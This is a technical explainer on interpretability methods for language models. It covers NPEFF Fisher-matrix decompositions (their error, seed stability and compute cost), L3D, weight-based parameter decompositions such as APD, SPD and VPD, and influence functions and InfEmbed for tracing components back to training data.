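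Matena and Raffel built a classifier from the NPEFF coefficients of reviews in prompts without examples. It classified 88.7% of the reviews correctly, nearly as many as the model did when given six examples, and it agreed with the model's six-example answers 89.0% of the time. This fits the idea that the model already distinguishes positive from negative reviews in ways that its answers don't reflect. The LnP-tuned components also fit this idea, because their top examples share a true label but not a prediction.

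However, the classifier has an advantage over the model because it uses true labels. It can learn which coefficients go with positive reviews even if the model never uses that relationship. In the logistic example, if most reviews that mentioned popcorn were positive, a classifier could learn this from the popcorn component although the model gives the word no weight. The same could happen in a language model, since its gradients contain information about both the activations and how they affect the answer. The 88.7% accuracy therefore shows that the coefficients contain information about sentiment, but not that in-context learning uses the same components.

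If their errors were independent, two classifiers with accuracies of 88.7% and 91.6% would agree on about 82% of reviews, because both would be right on 81.2% and both wrong on about 1%. The observed agreement of 89.0% implies that both were wrong on just over 4%, so they shared many more errors than they would have in that case.

The classifier and the prompted model could share errors because they rely on similar information, or because some reviews are ambiguous or mislabelled and would cause problems for almost any classifier. Testing other classifiers with the same 88.7% accuracy, built from ordinary activations or from a different language model, would help to separate these explanations. If they also agreed with the prompted model about 89% of the time, the agreement would not be specific to NPEFF's components.

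## How complete, repeatable and costly is a decomposition?

NPEFF's components only approximate the Fisher matrices. Each matrix is scaled to a norm of 1, so the squared error per example is the fraction of the matrix's squared norm that the components leave unexplained. For the SST2 film reviews, Matena and Raffel report an error of about 0.39 with 512 components. Quadrupling the number of components to 2,048 reduced the error only to 0.32. With 2,048 components, the error on held-out reviews was 0.36, so the components partly fit peculiarities of the original examples.

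### What the components leave out

The 39% error is for the matrices, and the error is smaller for the gradients behind them. With two possible answers, each scaled matrix is uuᵀ for some vector u of length 1. If a single component along the unit vector h approximates it, the best coefficient is (u·h)², and the remaining error is 1 − (u·h)⁴. An error of 0.39 then means that u and h are 28 degrees apart, and that h leaves out 22% of the squared length of u. This gap is still substantial, because a weight change perpendicular to h, which would have no effect if the component were exact, could have 22% of the effect of an equal change along u.

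Some of the remainder is probably sensitivities found in only one or a few examples. Using a component to represent them improves NPEFF's fit only slightly.

Another part may come from combinations of factors that NPEFF has already found. On a two-answer task like SST2, an equal mixture of two perpendicular components leaves half of the squared norm unexplained even if both components are correct, as in the earlier G-NPEFF example.

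The remainder may also contain weaker factors that many examples share. Matena and Raffel found some evidence for this when they stopped the CLINC150 factorisation after 110 steps instead of the usual 4,000. The total error was only 7% higher than after the full run, but just 10.0% of the components were LnP-tuned (sharing a true label but not a prediction), compared with 21.3% at the end. The share of prediction-tuned components changed less, from 18.0% to 22.7%. The factors that best indicate polygenic behaviour therefore account for little of the error, and NPEFF finds many of them late, so a low error is weak evidence that it has found them all.

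### Repeating the decomposition

NPEFF starts from random numbers, so Matena and Raffel ran it with five random seeds on SST2 and CLINC150. For each pair of runs, they matched the components one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs, ignoring signs, so identical decompositions would score 1.

| Components | SST2, coefficients | SST2, pseudo-Fisher vectors | CLINC150, coefficients | CLINC150, pseudo-Fisher vectors |
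|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The overall statistics barely depend on the seed. With 512 components, the LnP-tuned share ranged from 14.6% to 16.0% on SST2 and from 18.9% to 21.3% on CLINC150. Individual components vary more between seeds. Component 20, which appears to represent praise for film-makers, came from a run with 512 components on SST2, the least repeatable setting in the table. Another seed might produce a component with a similar direction that ranks the reviews noticeably differently.

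Matena and Raffel suggest that SST2 has fewer major factors, so additional components pick up minor and noisier ones. SST2's rank-one matrices may also contribute. They make NPEFF behave somewhat like a clustering method, and the group boundaries could easily shift between runs.

The coefficients vary more than the vectors partly because each coefficient depends on all the other components. In the earlier example with components along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an input that matched the second component exactly had a coefficient of zero for the first. Suppose another run finds the same first component but a second along (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to its counterpart. The best coefficients for the same input are now 0.35 and 0.79, so its coefficient for the first component has grown from zero to 0.35 even though that component didn't change.

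Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that learning the same feature directions every time doesn't guarantee the same feature activations. In standard autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of features active on an input overlapped by only 40%. The proof relies on directions that allow several equally good descriptions of one input. This is less likely in NPEFF, which has far fewer components than entries in each compressed row, so the problem with its coefficients is probably more sensitivity to small changes than ambiguity.

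The high similarity of the pseudo-Fisher vectors also needs a baseline. All the SST2 components describe sensitivity to the same choice between "positive" and "negative", so even unrelated ones may overlap. The average similarity between unmatched components would show how much of the 0.85 comes from this overlap.

An average can also hide a mixture of very stable and very unstable components. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found such a mixture in autoencoders, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart by two measures, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M. Overlap fell as the number of features grew, much as it does for NPEFF on SST2. These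 percentages can't be compared directly with NPEFF's average similarities, especially as the autoencoders were much larger.

A feature that doesn't reappear across runs may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer and measured how often each feature recurred. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. Yet together the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seemed to be dividing a shared region in different ways. If NPEFF also does this, a group of related components could be meaningful even though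 the boundaries between them are arbitrary. Researchers could measure how often each component recurs to learn which ones they can safely interpret individually.

### How components split

Which components appear also depends on how many the researcher asks for. As that number grows, a general component tends to split into more specific ones. In the 2023 experiments on sentence pairs, a component for contradictory words could split into one for colours and another for "cat" and "dog".

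Matena and Raffel compared decompositions with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 components. They matched each component in a larger decomposition to the component in a smaller one with the most similar coefficients. Almost every component in the smaller decomposition had at least one counterpart. When a component in the smaller decomposition was tuned to a prediction, on average 85.9% of its counterparts were tuned to the same prediction on SST2, compared with 47.1% on CLINC150.

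The lower figure isn't necessarily the weaker result. About 69% of the components in the main SST2 decomposition are prediction-tuned, and there are only two possible predictions, so a component chosen at random would match between 35% and 69% of the time, depending on how evenly the prediction-tuned components are split between the two predictions. On CLINC150, only about 23% are prediction-tuned and there are 151 intents, so chance matches should be much rarer unless the model favours a few intents.

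The CLINC150 figure also depends on the size of the smaller decomposition. Only 26.1% of the counterparts kept the same tuning between the decompositions with 32 and 128 components, compared with 68.8% between those with 256 and 512. With 32 components for 151 intents, each component has to cover nearly five intents on average. Matena and Raffel suggest that some of these components represent several predictions, one of which fills the top 16 places.

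Splitting makes it hard to treat components as the indivisible skills of the quanta hypothesis, since no particular number of components is clearly correct. A split also doesn't always reflect a real distinction in the model. If the gradients in a group vary continuously, dividing the group anywhere will reduce the squared error. Real subgroups should reappear with different seeds, so the falling similarity on SST2 suggests that at least some of its finer divisions are arbitrary.

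### When the components are unique

As input C showed earlier, a matrix such as diag(1, 1)/√2 can't determine its components without other examples. Kruskal's theorem, which Domanov and De Lathauwer review, gives conditions under which an exact decomposition is unique. Suppose that no component vector is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible as long as there are no more components than entries in each vector. The decomposition is then unique if no two components have proportional coefficients across the examples. With diag(1, 1)/√2 as the only example, each component has a single coefficient, so the two components' coefficients are proportional. Adding an example that contains only the first component gives the coefficient lists (0.71, 1) and (0.71, 0), which aren't proportional. In practice, two components that nearly always occur together in similar amounts will be hard to separate.

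The number of components is unlikely to be the limiting factor. Domanov and De Lathauwer also have a result for decompositions with more components than each vector has entries. For vectors with 8,192 entries, almost all decompositions with up to 33.5 million components are unique, provided there are at least as many examples as components.

The large remainder is a more serious obstacle to applying these theorems. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) extends Kruskal's theorem to inexact data, proving that the components can still be approximately recovered if the error is small enough. However, the permitted error shrinks as the problem grows, and an unexplained share of 39% is large. *Semialgebraic Geometry of Nonnegative Tensor Rank* (2016) shows that when all the numbers in the data and the components are non-negative, almost every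 dataset has a single best approximation with a given number of components. Fisher matrices can contain negative entries, so this result doesn't cover NPEFF either.

### Good fits with the wrong components

Even if the best solution is unique, a method that improves a starting guess may stop at a worse one. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a simple example for sparse autoencoders. The data have two true features and the autoencoder has two units. One unit responds equally to both features and the other never responds. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error, although a perfect solution exists. They prove that such stopping points are widespread, and that some solutions have zero error but contain none of the true features.

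Their theorems don't cover NPEFF, but it can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose two examples have the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), the first component has settled on (1, 0), and both of the second component's coefficients have reached zero. Neither update can then bring the second component back into use, so the second example remains completely unexplained, although two components could fit both examples perfectly. Training only the vectors at first makes this less likely, but doesn't rule out every poor solution.

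Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a solution is correct. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They all reached the same kind of solution, which reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. The typical similarity between a learned direction and the nearest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for recovery.

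Other autoencoders have done better. In an artificial test by Tang and colleagues, a common type called TopK recovered 85% of 1,000 true features at the same threshold, while an older type recovered none. The outcome depends on the method and the data. NPEFF could be tested similarly by building artificial Fisher matrices from known components, adding a remainder of about 39%, and counting how many components it recovers.

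### The scale of the weights

The components also depend on how the network's weights are scaled. Suppose the weight w₂ is replaced by 10v₂, where v₂ is a new weight. The network makes the same predictions, but changing v₂ has ten times the effect of changing w₂ by the same amount, so its gradient is ten times as large. The KL formula still gives the same result, because the same change to the network now requires a δ one tenth as large in that entry. NPEFF minimises a squared error that doesn't correct for scale, so larger gradient entries have more influence on the components.

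This can change which examples appear to belong together. If two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the gradients are perpendicular, so NPEFF needs two components to fit the examples well. After the replacement, the gradients are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and a single component along (0, 1) fits both scaled matrices with an error of only 0.02 each, although the network behaves exactly as before.

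Real networks allow similar changes. Many contain units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten doesn't change the predictions, but it makes the gradients for the incoming weights ten times smaller and those for the outgoing weights ten times larger. The query and key weights in transformers can be changed in a similar way, because their product determines where the model attends.

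For one trained model, the scale is the same in every run, so it can't explain differences between seeds. But the components partly reflect the scale that training happened to produce. Whitening, which rescales gradients by the curvature of the loss, can reduce this dependence. NPEFF's scaling doesn't reduce it, because dividing all the entries of an example's matrix by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

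That scaling also discards how sensitive each prediction is overall, so the error of 0.39 isn't the share of actual prediction changes that the components fail to explain. That share could be lower if the components fit sensitive predictions better than confident ones, and higher if they fit them worse. Weighting each example's error by the original size of its matrix would give a better estimate.

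### Computing time and model size

Computing the Fisher matrices takes most of the time. These are Matena and Raffel's figures for SmolLM2-360M on one A6000 graphics card:

| | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix, seconds per example | 0.49 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Gradient, seconds per example | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| Activations, seconds per example | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
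| NPEFF factorisation, total minutes | 15 | 197 | 11 | 142 |

Full NPEFF takes about 97 hours to compute the Fisher matrices for 100,000 Yahoo questions, at 3.5 seconds each, and about 3.3 more to factorise them. G-NPEFF, which uses only the gradient for the predicted answer, takes about 12 hours in total. A sparse autoencoder takes about two hours, including computing the activations. The extra time for full NPEFF is easiest to justify when a task has many plausible answers, because G-NPEFF then misses most of the LnP-tuned components.

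Stopping the factorisation early saves little time overall, because computing the Fisher matrices takes much longer. On CLINC150, the most aggressive early stopping cut the factorisation from 649 seconds to 18, but the full factorisation takes only as long as computing the Fisher matrices for 81 examples. Repeating the factorisation also adds relatively little time. Four more seeds on the Yahoo questions would add about 13 hours to the original 100 hours, and would show which components recur.

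Memory is a tighter constraint on the factorisation. The factorisation used up to 35 GiB on the Yahoo questions, compared with 10 GiB for G-NPEFF and 0.3 GiB for the autoencoder. Matena and Raffel's program can divide the examples among several graphics cards, each with its own copy of the component vectors.

The largest model tested was SmolLM2-1.7B, which was used only for the tuning measures. The 2026 tests of changing the weights used models of about 360 million parameters.

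The time to compute a Fisher matrix grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the Yahoo questions would take about 19,000 hours on hardware of the same speed, although many machines could share the work. The factorisation would take no longer if the compressed rows stayed the same length, but recovering the full directions would be harder. Donoho and Tanner's theory gives a rough estimate that 8,192 measurements could recover about 260 nonzero weights in the larger model, compared with about 380 in SmolLM2-360M. Longer compressed rows would help, but the factorisation would then be slower and use more memory.

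## What changes when something other than the Fisher matrix is decomposed?

NPEFF's Fisher matrices don't show which answers become more likely when the weights change. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced L3D, which keeps this information by decomposing gradients instead, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They name NPEFF as an earlier method with the same goal.

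L3D starts from the divergence between the model's output on one example and a reference output, the model's output on another example chosen at random. The gradient of this divergence shows how a small change in each parameter would move the first output towards or away from the reference.

### Why the reference output matters

L3D can't use the model's own output as the reference, because the divergence would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero for every example. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the first informative term in this case is the second derivative, which for the KL divergence is the Fisher matrix. NPEFF therefore decomposes the curvature of the divergence around the model's own output, while L3D decomposes the gradient of the divergence from a different output.

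Chrisman and colleagues considered two alternatives to using another example's output as the reference. A uniform output gives every answer the same probability, which would favour components that affect unusually high or low outputs. The average output over the dataset is more realistic, but averaging can remove correlations between answers and produce an output unlike any the model gives. Using another example's output avoids both problems but adds noise, because the gradient for an example changes with each random draw. All three worked reasonably well in early prototypes, though the team didn't compare them rigorously.

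In the logistic model from earlier, x = (1, 2) and the predicted probability of "yes" is 0.9. The gradient of KL(reference ‖ prediction) is then (0.9 − r)x, where r is the reference's probability of "yes". A reference of 0.3 gives (0.6, 1.2), and a reference of 0.99 gives (−0.09, −0.18). The gradient's sign and length depend on the reference, but both gradients lie along x, which is also the only direction in which the Fisher matrix has a nonzero eigenvalue.

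With three answers, the choice of reference can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reference has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the gradient compares the second answer with the third and leaves out the first. If the reference has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the gradient compares the first two. Each gradient captures one contrast between answers, so L3D needs many references to cover what a single Fisher matrix contains. L3D also misses any contrast that never occurs between two outputs in the dataset.

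### How L3D learns its components

For each batch of examples, L3D repeats these steps:

1. Pair each example with a random reference and compute the gradient of the divergence.
2. Encode the gradient by multiplying it by a learned matrix, which gives one coefficient per component.
3. Keep the coefficients with the largest absolute values in the batch (10% of them in all the experiments) and set the rest to zero.
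4. Decode by adding up the components, each multiplied by its coefficient.
5. Divide the length of the part that this sum misses by the length of the original gradient, and adjust the encoder and the components to reduce the result.

These coefficients can be negative, unlike NPEFF's. To find a component's top examples, Chrisman and colleagues average the coefficient's absolute value over several references.

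The encoder is separate from the components, which helps when components overlap. Suppose the components are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a gradient matches the second exactly. Its dot product with the first is still 0.8, even though the first is absent. An encoder with rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) gives the correct coefficients, 0 and 1.

L3D also requires each component to have low rank, though in a different sense from NPEFF. In both methods a component is a single direction in parameter space, but in L3D its entries for each weight matrix must also form a low-rank matrix. L3D stores this matrix as a small core matrix and two thin ones (a Tucker decomposition). For a 250 × 250 weight matrix and a 25 × 25 core, this takes 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500. Chrisman and colleagues use the constraint partly to save computing resources and partly because they expect a specialised circuit to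 handle few features. L3D doesn't need compressed sensing to recover the components because they are already expressed in the model's own weights.

### Toy models with known answers

The first test used a small network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Since only a few inputs are nonzero at a time, the network can store all five in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. L3D found five components, each of which encodes and decodes one input, and their directions were nearly parallel to the true ones. Moving the weights along a component mainly changed the output for that component's input, and a large enough move switched that output off.

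The reconstruction error was still 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between inputs that are active together. This error is a ratio of lengths, so the components miss only about 4% of the squared length. NPEFF's error of 39% on film reviews was a share of the squared norm of Fisher matrices, so the two errors aren't comparable.

In that network, each input has its own weights. In the second test, circuits shared weights, as they probably do in real networks. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs learned to compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the weights leading to one output had to carry information about many inputs. L3D again found one component per input, with an error of 6.4%. Estimates of the sums' coefficients, traced from the weights in each component, correlated with the true values (r² = 0.92). L3D could therefore separate overlapping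 circuits in this test, though the task was almost entirely linear.

A third network had 30 inputs in groups of five, and the inputs within each group were always active together, so each group's circuit should have had rank five. L3D found components for the groups, but rank-one components reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a component contains the whole circuit. Training also got stuck less often when L3D had more components than it needed.

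The hardest network had four hidden layers and squared each of five inputs. L3D found a component for each input, but the error was 32%. Much of this error probably came from the fixed 10% setting, which allowed an average of only half a component per example. The first network also had five components and the same setting, so the setting may also explain part of its 19% error. Moving the squaring network's weights along one component mostly affected the matching output, but larger moves began to change other outputs.

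### Results on a transformer and an image classifier

Chrisman and colleagues then decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, using 100 components and 10,000 short texts. Most components seemed to have a recognisable theme. The top examples for one component end in "Once upon", and those for another end in "said, 'Thank" or similar phrases, where the next word is "you". A third involves the word after phrases such as "shook his" and "look at each". As in gradient clustering, many themes are stock phrases whose next word is almost inevitable.

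The error was 40%, possibly because 100 components were too few. The error was lower (23%) for a convolutional block of the image classifier MobileNet-v3-small, but the components were harder to interpret. Some responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, and 40% of the components were never active.

This is much weaker evidence than Matena and Raffel have for NPEFF. The researchers read the lists themselves, without independent raters or random lists for comparison, and didn't report changing the weights of either network. They describe the results as preliminary and say they did little tuning. They also warn that a gradient describes only small changes, which may be misleading for some circuits. They add that it is unclear whether a circuit used on every input should count as a component.

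### Decomposing the weights themselves

Gradient and Fisher components describe how a model would respond to changes in its weights. Other methods split the weights themselves into components that add up to the trained model's weights. In the logistic model, the weights (3, 2) are the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 2), but also of many other pairs, so these methods need further rules to choose between them.

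*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favours low-rank components. On the five-input superposition network, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. APD is computationally demanding because each component is as large as the whole network, and its results depend heavily on how many components the researcher allows per input.

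*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method less computationally demanding by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. SPD trains a small network to predict each piece's importance for an input, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece must therefore stay intact if its importance is 1, but can be shrunk by any amount or removed if its importance is 0. SPD recovered the superposition network with almost no shortening.

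APD and SPD gave different decompositions of another toy network, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD treated it as a single mechanism of rank 50. The SPD team thinks APD was wrong because it allowed an unsuitable number of components per input. Both sets of components were trained to sum to the same weights, so that requirement couldn't show which decomposition was right.

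*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a 67-million-parameter language model except its embeddings. Their method, VPD, searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, instead of relying only on random removals. It found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. When the model used only the pieces with an importance above zero, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute.

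### What the sum requirement buys

Because the components must sum to the weights, each one can be turned off by subtracting it from the weights. This helps with two problems described earlier. One is the Fisher component for an unused weight, as in the "popcorn" example. A weight decomposition doesn't need such a component, because a zero weight adds nothing to the sum.

The other problem is that confident predictions barely respond to small changes in the weights. When the logistic model gives a probability of 0.99, the KL divergence from setting both weights to zero is about 0.10 if estimated from the Fisher matrix. The probability would actually fall to 0.5, a divergence of 0.64. Methods that remove components measure the actual change, while L3D and NPEFF extrapolate from the effects of very small changes.

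Braun and colleagues also argue that the requirement prevents components from splitting indefinitely. If a layer applies one linear operation to every input, a method that only has to reconstruct the layer's outputs can keep adding narrower components for narrower groups of inputs. A method whose components must add up to the layer's weights has less freedom to do this. SPD passed a simple test of this argument by splitting an added two-by-two identity matrix into two rank-one pieces, the fewest possible, and leaving the other available pieces almost empty. NPEFF has no such limit, and its components became more specific as their number grew.

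Yet components can sum to the weights and still be meaningless. The VPD paper describes a decomposition with a separate made-up component for each input, plus one more that makes the components sum to the model's weights. Suppose the logistic model has weights (1.318, 0.439), which give a probability of 0.9 for both (1, 2) and (2, −1). The component (2.197, 0) by itself gives the right prediction for the first input, and (0, −2.197) by itself gives the right prediction for the second. Adding (−0.879, 2.636) makes all three sum to the real weights, but neither of the first two components resembles how the model works.

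Removing components in different combinations exposes the trick. Keeping the second component while the model processes the first input lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, although that component was supposed to be irrelevant. VPD therefore requires every combination of removals to preserve the output, but it only partly succeeds. A 20-step search for damaging combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, and a 320-step search produced 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be neither possible nor desirable, but they don't know how much is enough.

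### What it costs

VPD's components must account for all the weights in the part of the model under study, including those irrelevant to the examples of interest. By contrast, NPEFF can restrict its analysis to the choice between "positive" and "negative" on film reviews, and L3D could compare chosen pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour. The VPD team suggests that decomposing a model for a subset of the data might also take less compute, but hasn't tested this.

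It is also unclear how well the approach works in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) dropped the sum requirement from their method, ASPD, after finding that VPD's losses for summing and removal had mixed or negative effects. ASPD learns features of the model's activations together with rank-one pieces of a weight matrix, and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output on real text. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, then showed a language model four examples from one component and one from another. They asked it to pick the odd one out, a test on which guessing would score 0.20.

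| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

VPD was no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. The comparison comes from ASPD's developers. It also doesn't show that the sum requirement caused the poor results, because ASPD differs from VPD in several ways. Giving VPD a similar training signal from the matrix's output raised its scores on the two larger models only to 0.25 and 0.24.

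Finding a group of examples and a direction that affects it takes less computation with gradient and Fisher components than with weight components. Weight components are better suited to showing what the model already uses, provided that removing them works as intended. The approaches could also be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing the gradient from a training step in terms of VPD's weight components, which might show whether the step strengthened, weakened or altered existing mechanisms, or created new ones.

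## How can a component be linked to the training data that produced it?

The examples that created a component may differ from the ones that depend on it now. A researcher can test which examples depend on it by changing the trained model's weights, but testing which examples created it requires changing the training data and training the model again.

NPEFF provides evidence of which inputs a component matters for, but not of which training data produced it. Matena and Raffel learned their components from 60,000 film-review examples, 100,000 Yahoo questions, 23,700 requests to a digital assistant and 133,838 trivia questions. The component for mild disappointment in film reviews may still come from product complaints, sports reports or any other text the model saw in pretraining. Matena and Raffel left training data attribution out of their comparisons because it explains behaviour through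 training examples instead of abstract factors.

A component may not come from any particular training examples. In the earlier "popcorn" example, the model would be sensitive to its unused weight even if no training review had mentioned the word.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. The derivation assumes that training has minimised the average loss over N examples, so the gradients of their losses sum to zero. Without one example, whose gradient is g_train, the remaining gradients sum to −g_train. To reach the new minimum, the weights have to move by about H⁻¹g_train/N, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on a test example with gradient g_test then changes by about

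g_testᵀH⁻¹g_train / N.

If this is positive, the test loss would rise without the training example, so the example helped. Some papers use the opposite sign.

Matena and Raffel point out that a common substitute for the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, equals the Fisher matrix for transformer language models. Here F is the average of the per-example Fisher matrices over the training data. Since F⁻¹ is F^(−1/2) multiplied by itself, g_testᵀF⁻¹g_train is the dot product of two whitened gradients, F^(−1/2)g_test and F^(−1/2)g_train. (The factor 1/N is the same for every training example, so it is convenient to leave it out.)

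Whitening shrinks the gradient in directions where the predictions are very sensitive and stretches it where they are not. It also removes the dependence on weight scale that affects NPEFF. Rescaling a weight so that its gradients become ten times as large makes the corresponding curvature 100 times as large, and the two effects cancel in the dot product. In practice they cancel only approximately, because programs usually add a small constant to F's diagonal to make it invertible.

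Large networks don't meet the assumptions behind the derivation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that training rarely reaches a minimum and that the loss surface often has flat or downward-curving directions. F is also too large to invert directly, so researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which handles the network layer by layer. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret influence as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do.

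### Splitting influence by component

Suppose that both whitened gradients are sums of the same components, with coefficients aⱼ for the test example and bⱼ for the training example. If the components are perpendicular and have length 1, the influence is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Each term is the influence that passes through one component. To first order, a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, so the group's influence through component j is aⱼ times the sum of its members' bⱼ.

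For example, if a model has two weights and F = diag(4, 1), whitening halves the first entry of each gradient and leaves the second unchanged. The test gradient (4, 1) becomes (2, 1), and the components are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Whitened gradient | Through component 1 | Through component 2 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
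| R | (0, −6) | (0, −6) | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| All three | | | 4 | −5 | −1 |

With 1,000 training examples, removing all three would lower the test loss by an estimated 0.001. This total is small because two larger effects nearly cancel. The group helps the test example through the first component and harms it slightly more through the second.

Real components are rarely perpendicular, so the sum also contains terms such as a₁b₂(d₁·d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the components' directions. These terms can't be assigned to a single component. The components also leave part of each gradient unexplained. If they miss 22% of each gradient's squared length, as NPEFF's components typically would on film reviews, the unexplained parts can contribute up to 0.22 times the product of the gradients' lengths. That can exceed the explained part when the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

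NPEFF's coefficients can't replace aⱼ and bⱼ, because a Fisher matrix doesn't preserve the gradient's sign. R's gradient (0, −6) and the opposite gradient (0, 6) have the same outer product, but their influences are −6 and 6. A researcher could still use an NPEFF direction h by calculating hᵀF⁻¹g_train for each training example. This estimates, up to the factor 1/N, how far the weights would move along h if that example were left out of training. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) links components to training data more directly, by learning them from the training gradients.

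*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) also replaces the single test example with a direction, but uses one in the model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder feature. The paper reports that this performs comparably to ordinary influence functions on datasets that induce broad misbehaviour in models and on real post-training data. A simpler approximation, which only measures how far training examples lie along the direction, did about as well and was more than ten times faster.

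### What scaling and projection remove

Many methods scale gradients to length 1 so that a few very large ones don't dominate. In the example above, this changes the influences of P, Q and R to 0.9, 0.9 and −0.4, which sum to 1.4. The group now appears to help the test example, although its actual influence is negative. Scaling keeps each gradient's direction but discards its original length, which is needed to calculate the group's total influence.

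Scaling can also rank the wrong examples too highly. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the training sentences behind a model's factual knowledge, 22% of the most influential ones were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short example.

Random projection causes a different problem, because inverting a compressed Fisher matrix doesn't give the same result as compressing its inverse. Suppose a projection reduces the two entries of each gradient to one number by either adding or subtracting them. The compressed F is 5 in both cases. Adding happens to give the correct influences of 2, 3 and −6. Subtracting gives 1.2, 0.6 and 3.6, so the most harmful example appears to be the most helpful. For ordinary dot products, the errors from adding and subtracting would average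 out, but here they don't. The problem shrinks as the compressed vectors get more entries, and whitening the gradients before projecting them avoids it.

Even then, projection adds noise, which affects single examples more than groups. At NPEFF's compressed length of 8,192 numbers, the noise hides a true similarity of 0.001 between one training example and the test example. Across 10,000 such examples, the true similarities add up to 10, and the error in that total is only about 1.1 if the examples' gradients are otherwise mostly unrelated.

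### Clustering influence embeddings

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method that uses whitened gradients to look for groups of test examples on which a model is "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples influence them in similar ways.

A full record of the training data's influence on a test example would need one number per training example. InfEmbed instead approximates the Hessian by its 100 strongest directions and whitens each example's gradient within them, which gives an influence embedding of 100 numbers. The dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other, so test examples with similar embeddings are influenced similarly by every training example. K-means clustering then groups the test examples by their embeddings.

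To explain a group, InfEmbed sums its members' embeddings and finds the training examples whose dot products with the sum are most negative. These examples, called the group's opponents, do the most harm to the model's predictions on the group.

On ImageNet, one group of errors contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The opponents came from various classes, but all the ones shown contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. A reader who saw only the test images would probably not have guessed the connection.

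The dcbench benchmark measures how well such methods recover planted errors, using 1,235 models trained on altered data. The table gives the share of a group's top ten examples that belonged to the planted error, with the result for Domino, the best earlier method, in brackets.

| Data | Rare examples | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.55 (0.45) | 0.67 (0.60) |
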